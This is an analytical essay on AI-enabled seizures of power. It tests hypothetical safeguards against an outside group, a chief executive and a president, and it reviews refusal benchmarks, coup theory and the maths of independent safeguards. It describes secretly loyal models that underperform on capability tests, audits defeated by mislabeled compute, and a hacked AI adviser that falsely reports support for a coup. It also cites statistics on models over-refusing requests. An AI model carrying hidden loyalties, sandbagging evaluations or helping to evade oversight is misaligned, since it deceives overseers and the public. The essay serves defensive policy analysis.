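*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests to shift power that involved no illegal means. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. The rate was 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models also refused 20.3% of a comparison set of sensitive requests that shifted no power, so some of these refusals may reflect general caution. The test used single messages with the models' reasoning switched off, and an early check on eight models suggested that reasoning makes refusal less likely. A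 persistent user might also be refused less often, since *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks* warns that single-message tests can miss how models behave under sustained pressure from authority.

Models also defer to rules that may not deserve it. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, often after discussing why the rule was questionable. Refusing to help someone evade a rule is different from enforcing it, but the result gives little reason to expect a model to resist an illegitimate government that has changed the law.

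These tests also use models as their developers supply them. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his test to train and evaluate Claude, which could improve the model that ordinary officials use. But he concedes that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful government official will always be able to get round a model's guardrails. He argues that restraining them requires rules outside the model.

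## Testing the safeguards against a determined small group

A fair test of these rules is whether they would stop someone if all of them were in force at once. Suppose the United States adopted the main proposals alongside its existing law. It would then have a registry of domestic chips, monitoring of large data centres, licences for the biggest clusters, a ban on using AI to track political opponents, daily compute logs at AI companies, and law-following AI in government. Suppose also that three groups try to get past these safeguards, and that each knows the rules and has several months to plan.

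### An outside group that wants a large system

A hypothetical group of thirty people with a rich backer wants an AI system that can break into government networks. They worry that a developer could cut off their access to its model, so they plan to train their own at the scale of GPT-4. Under the assumptions behind the GPT-4 estimate, renting the 20,000 chips they need for about 39 days would cost about $105 million. Buying the chips at $40,000 each would cost $800 million, not including a building or electricity.

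The group first has to get past a cloud company, which must identify them and check that they have a licence. False company papers might be enough. But the run then takes 39 days, and on any of them the cloud company's engineers, the regulator's power monitor or a nervous recruit might raise the alarm. If the chance of detection is 5% each day, the chance of detection before the run ends is 86%. At 1% a day, it is 32%. The cloud company could suspend the account within hours, and the police would need only an ordinary warrant.

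Under the law in December 2026, the group would have an easier time. Current chip controls don't cover Americans who rent from an American company, and a run of this size is below California's threshold. The cloud company might still refuse them, but only out of commercial caution.

A sensible group would give up on the large system. It could download an open-weight model, remove its safety training and run it on a few dozen chips, too few to require a licence. The safeguards would still probably leave the group with a weaker model than its targets could buy. That would protect the targets only if they had used the better models to find and repair their own weak points.

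### A chief executive who diverts chips

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of a company with 100,000 chips sets aside 5,000 to build a version of its newest model that is secretly loyal to him. He also needs an unrestricted copy of the model, a few engineers or AI systems to do the work, and a cover story. At the chip speed used in the GPT-4 estimate, 5,000 chips could do about 58% of GPT-4's training run in 90 days. Further training an existing model would take much less computing power.

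He first has to get past the people who approve access to unrestricted models. He tells them the project is safety research, and the compute log records it under that label. Suppose an outside auditor picks 60 of the company's chip-hours at random each month and checks what ran in them. The project uses 5% of the chips, so there is a 95% chance that the sample includes some of it. But if the auditor recognizes the mislabeled work only one time in five, the chance of catching the project in a given month falls to about 45%.

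An audit may fail to catch a small group misusing a company's AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* observes that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so an auditor may have to rely on the company's own staff to explain a computing job. Forethought adds that an executive could tell a model secretly loyal to him to do badly on tests of its abilities, so that outsiders underestimate it.

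The engineers who prepare the training data are more likely than the auditor to notice what the group is doing. If an engineer reports it, the board can dismiss the chief executive the same day, unless he controls the board. A state attorney general could ask a court for an urgent order, which might take days or weeks.

Even if nobody notices the secret loyalty, the executive is still far from taking power. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that armed forces would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and that contractors and military reviewers would check the designs. He thinks it might be impossible to get a secret loyalty into all of the systems. It would be easier if one company's AI designed most of them.

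### A president who orders surveillance of opponents

Suppose a president whose party faces an election in a year tells a security agency to find out what a million opposition activists and donors are planning. Under the assumptions of the earlier surveillance example, reading all their messages would take about six chips, which fit in a single server. The registry, the licences and the power monitors would therefore not constrain the agency. It would need the messages, a downloadable model, and a few people willing to run the model on them.

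The agency's lawyers must first decide whether the ban on tracking opponents applies, but the president can have the attorney general declare that the activists threaten national security and tell the lawyers to treat that opinion as final. A phone company could then insist on a court order before handing over the activists' messages, but the agency may already hold intercepted messages and can buy location data from a broker. If its law-following AI refuses to read the messages, officials can install a model that doesn't refuse.

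Perhaps 20 people would know enough to object, including programmers, lawyers and phone company staff. A judge could order the agency to stop within days of hearing from one of them, although the officers who would enforce the order work for the president. But judges and legislators usually find out very late, which is the harder problem. The live face-recognition alerts in New Orleans ran for about two years before a newspaper exposed them, and the FBI's improper searches continued for years after government lawyers first noticed them. The agency in this example could start reading within a week and would have almost a year before the election.

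### Which safeguard stops which group

The ratings below assume that each safeguard works as designed until someone avoids it or takes it over.

| Safeguard | Outside group | Company leadership | Government leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Good against a large cluster, but a few dozen chips escape notice | Weak, because everyone already knows the company has the chips | Weak, because the executive keeps the registry and can leave out its own chips |
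| Monitoring of chip use | Good, because a long training run gives people many chances to notice it | Fair, because a log shows missing chip-hours but can contain false labels | Weak, because surveillance needs few chips and looks like ordinary inference |
| Licences and shared keys | Good, because the group controls none of the key holders | Fair, because a refusal can stop a new cluster but the company already has a licence for the old one | Weak, because the president can appoint or pressure the key holders |
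| Bans on particular uses | Fair, because the police will enforce them once they find the group | Fair, for the same reason, though plotting with AI may not fit any ban | Weak, because leaders can claim a security exemption or change the law |
| Limits on security agencies | None, because they don't apply to private citizens | None, unless the company is working for an agency | Fair, because judges with life tenure can object if someone tells them |
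| Contract terms | Weak, because nobody can enforce the terms of a published model against a hidden user | None, because the company writes the terms | Weak, because an agency can change supplier |
| Duties on AI companies | Fair, because they make models harder to steal but don't protect published ones | Fair, because staff and auditors may report him but he may control the board | Weak, because a federal contract can release a company from some state duties |
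| Law-following AI | Weak, because the group can retrain a downloaded model | Weak, because the company can build a version that obeys | Fair, until the agency installs another model |

None of the safeguards rates better than fair against a head of government. Adding more might not change that, because many of them depend on people the president can dismiss.

### Why independence matters more than number

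Suppose a group has to get past four safeguards, each of which fails 30% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, all four fail in 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or about 0.8%, of attempts, so four mediocre safeguards can together make a strong defence.

Now suppose that one office can switch off all four, and that the group has a chance *c* of getting the office to do so. The group's chance of success becomes

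*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.0081

If *c* is 30%, the group's chance of getting through is 30.6%, almost the same as its chance of winning over the office. For a president who already commands the office, *c* is close to 100% and the four safeguards provide almost no protection.

| Safeguards, each failing 30% of the time | Chance that the group gets through |
|---|---|
| Two, independent | 9% |
| Four, independent | 0.8% |
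| Four, under an office the group wins over 10% of the time | 10.7% |
| Five, under the same office | 10.2% |
| Four, under an office the group wins over 5% of the time | 5.8% |
| Eight, under an office the group wins over 30% of the time | 30% |

Two independent safeguards are more likely to stop the group here than five controlled by a single office, even if the group has only a one in ten chance of winning over that office. When one office controls all the safeguards, adding a fifth barely reduces the risk, but halving the group's chance of winning over the office nearly halves it.

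Safeguards can fail together even if no office controls them all. If four regulators rely on the same company report and it is false, all four will be wrong. Shared software can also cause safeguards to fail together. Forethought warns that if one developer's AI designs most military systems, the systems may have the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a few could take over most of them.

Davidson suggests keeping such systems separate by having one company's AI control a military robot and another company's AI able only to shut it down. If each AI had an independent 10% chance of a secret loyalty, there would be only a 1% chance that both were disloyal, and to work together they would also have to serve the same person. But this arrangement would not restrain a president who could order both companies to remove the shutdown.

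Small chances also add up over many attempts. If 100 outside groups each had a 0.8% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 56%. A country has only one head of government at a time, but that person can keep trying for years.

### Whether modest obstacles deter most usurpers

Forethought argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they had easy access to the means but would not spend years removing obstacles. Safeguards could then "head off the majority of coup attempts", even if a determined leader could remove them. Suppose ten leaders would seize power if it were easy, and eight of them are opportunists. Safeguards that deterred only those eight would still prevent 80% of the attempts.

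Forethought also argues that no single party can remove certain safeguards alone. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service, and a leader who abolished shared decision-making would take power from other influential people, who could resist. Safeguards that take little time or effort are also harder to attack. An executive can complain about a security rule that takes up an hour of his researchers' day, but he can't use that excuse to remove a rule they barely notice.

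The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports the argument about contracts. Hegseth could not rewrite Anthropic's terms on his own, but he could exclude the company and use suppliers that accepted all lawful uses. The dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board are a worse sign, because other powerful people objected and the board still lost the members it needed to make decisions.

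Critics of the opportunist argument expect a leader to remove the safeguards first, and Forethought accepts that this is a real risk. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the paper raised the possibility of a less obvious danger. A leader who took the warnings seriously might install allies to supervise or run the AI companies, so that anyone who did seize power would be on the leader's side. All the safeguards would still exist, but people loyal to the leader would operate them.

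Another reader replied that only one person or a small, tight-knit group can win that way, so anyone who tries it will probably lose. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* similarly argues that most powerful people have an interest in preventing a seizure of power, because a rival might benefit. This is a good reason to agree on safeguards early, while nobody knows who will have the advantage. The argument is less likely to persuade a president who already has loyal agencies and can see who would win.

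The critics are right about a group that has already decided to seize power and is planning around the safeguards. The opportunist argument may still hold for most leaders, but nobody can count the people who considered a coup and decided against it. 80,000 Hours says it is too early to know what works because so few people have tried anything. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up".

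### Coups that succeed or fail within hours

Research on military coups explains why a determined group can win with few supporters. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. According to Lawfare's review, Singh favours treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do, over treating it as a battle or an election among soldiers.

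An officer who hears that a coup has begun usually can't tell whether it will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. The choice can be written as a simple formula, although this version is only an illustration of Singh's idea. Let *J* be the officer's punishment for joining a coup that fails, and *L* the punishment for opposing one that succeeds. Joining is the safer choice if the officer thinks the chance of success is higher than

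*J* / (*J* + *L*)

If the punishment for joining a failed coup is as bad as the punishment for refusing to join a successful one, the officer joins when success seems more likely than failure. If the punishment for joining a failed coup is three times worse, the officer joins only when the chance of success seems higher than 75%. The formula doesn't include the officer's opinion of the government, so people may join a coup that they dislike.

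Coup plotters therefore try to make success look certain. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. They may also call the commanders together and declare that everyone in the room has already agreed. Each commander who keeps quiet then helps to convince the others. Orbach (2017), reviewing Singh's book, compares this to an old joke about winning a parliamentary vote by surrounding a hesitant politician with your supporters and telling him everyone else has decided.

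High rank helps plotters because a general, unlike a captain, can call that meeting. According to Australian Outlook, Singh found a strong link between plotters' rank and their success. This suggests that a head of government or senior commander is more dangerous than an outside group with the same AI.

An audit due next month cannot affect a coup like this. Opponents need to show quickly that the plotters have not won, for example through a broadcaster the plotters don't control or a legislature that can meet at night. South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it.

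The plotters could use AI to create a false impression of support for a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that every copy reports at once that the coup has broad support. Buying advisers from several suppliers would make that harder. Programming military robots to do nothing during a constitutional crisis would help plotters who controlled even a small share of them, though designers might think it the safest option.

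Singh's data end in 2000, and most of the evidence comes from countries with weaker institutions because, according to Davidson, coups are very rare in robust democracies. The theory may also explain less as machines replace soldiers, because a robot that follows its commander will do so whether or not others are expected to.

### Checks that disappear over years

Elected leaders can also take power slowly, through the kind of executive coup that Davidson describes. Nancy Bermeo and other political scientists cited by Forethought call this process "backsliding". The struggle is long, and the leader can lose. In Venezuela, opponents detained President Hugo Chávez in April 2002, but he returned to office within two days and stayed there until he died in 2013. Hungary's voters removed Orbán after 16 years.

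A slow process gives opponents many chances to resist, but each step may look too small to justify provoking a crisis. The steps that make an abuse possible can also come years before it. Orbán's government cut short the data-protection commissioner's term in 2011, and its 2025 law extended face recognition to petty offences. The government need not have planned the first decision to weaken oversight of the second.

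Advanced AI could speed this up by giving a leader better political advice than any opponent has. Forethought also compares a future AI economy to economies that depend on oil. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies depends less on ordinary taxpayers and has less reason to keep them content.

Safeguards against gradual change therefore have to take effect when someone removes a check, before any abuse occurs. A statute could, for example, suspend an agency's authority to run AI on intercepted messages whenever its oversight board has too few members to make decisions. Under such a rule, the dismissals of January 2025 would have immediately suspended that authority. A president could still order the agencies to continue, but that would openly break the law and give suppliers and officials a clear reason to refuse. The rule would also let a hostile Senate stop lawful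 surveillance by declining to confirm new board members, so Congress might hesitate to pass it.

### Spreading access or centralising it

Exclusive access to the best AI gives whoever is in charge of it an advantage if they try to seize power. One remedy is to give many other people the same access, but this also gives outside groups more places to steal the model from.

Suppose each organisation that holds a powerful model has a 3% chance each year of having it stolen. Suppose also that a usurper who controls one of these organisations must disable or win over all the others, with a 30% chance of success against each.

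| Organisations with access | Chance of a theft in a year | Chance that a usurper neutralises all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100% |
| 2 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 46% | Almost zero |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern is useful. The first few independent holders provide most of the protection against a usurper, while each additional holder raises the risk of theft. Five holders who all answer to one president count as one holder, as is also true of the safeguards.

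The right number also depends on what the model can do. Forethought would keep weapons design away from the public but have several government bodies oversee it. It would give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and AI research tools to company staff and auditors. It would usually share strategic advice widely, because a leader's opponents need it too and the public can use it without much danger. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, one of the paper's co-authors, also favours giving several branches of government the best AI systems, so that a legislature could examine a president's plans with advice as good as the president's own.

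Some Americans have called for the government to merge the leading AI projects into one. This could improve security and end the race between companies, which might leave more time for safety work. But no outside developer would have the skill to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on a single supplier. Davidson thinks the present arrangement has so few controls that a carefully designed central project might still be an improvement, though he would prefer several companies under strict regulation.

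*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risks, concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, because the result depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold the decision-makers to account. Access alone is not enough. The models needed for surveillance are already public, so the opposition can run the same model as the security agency but can't make a phone company hand over the president's messages.
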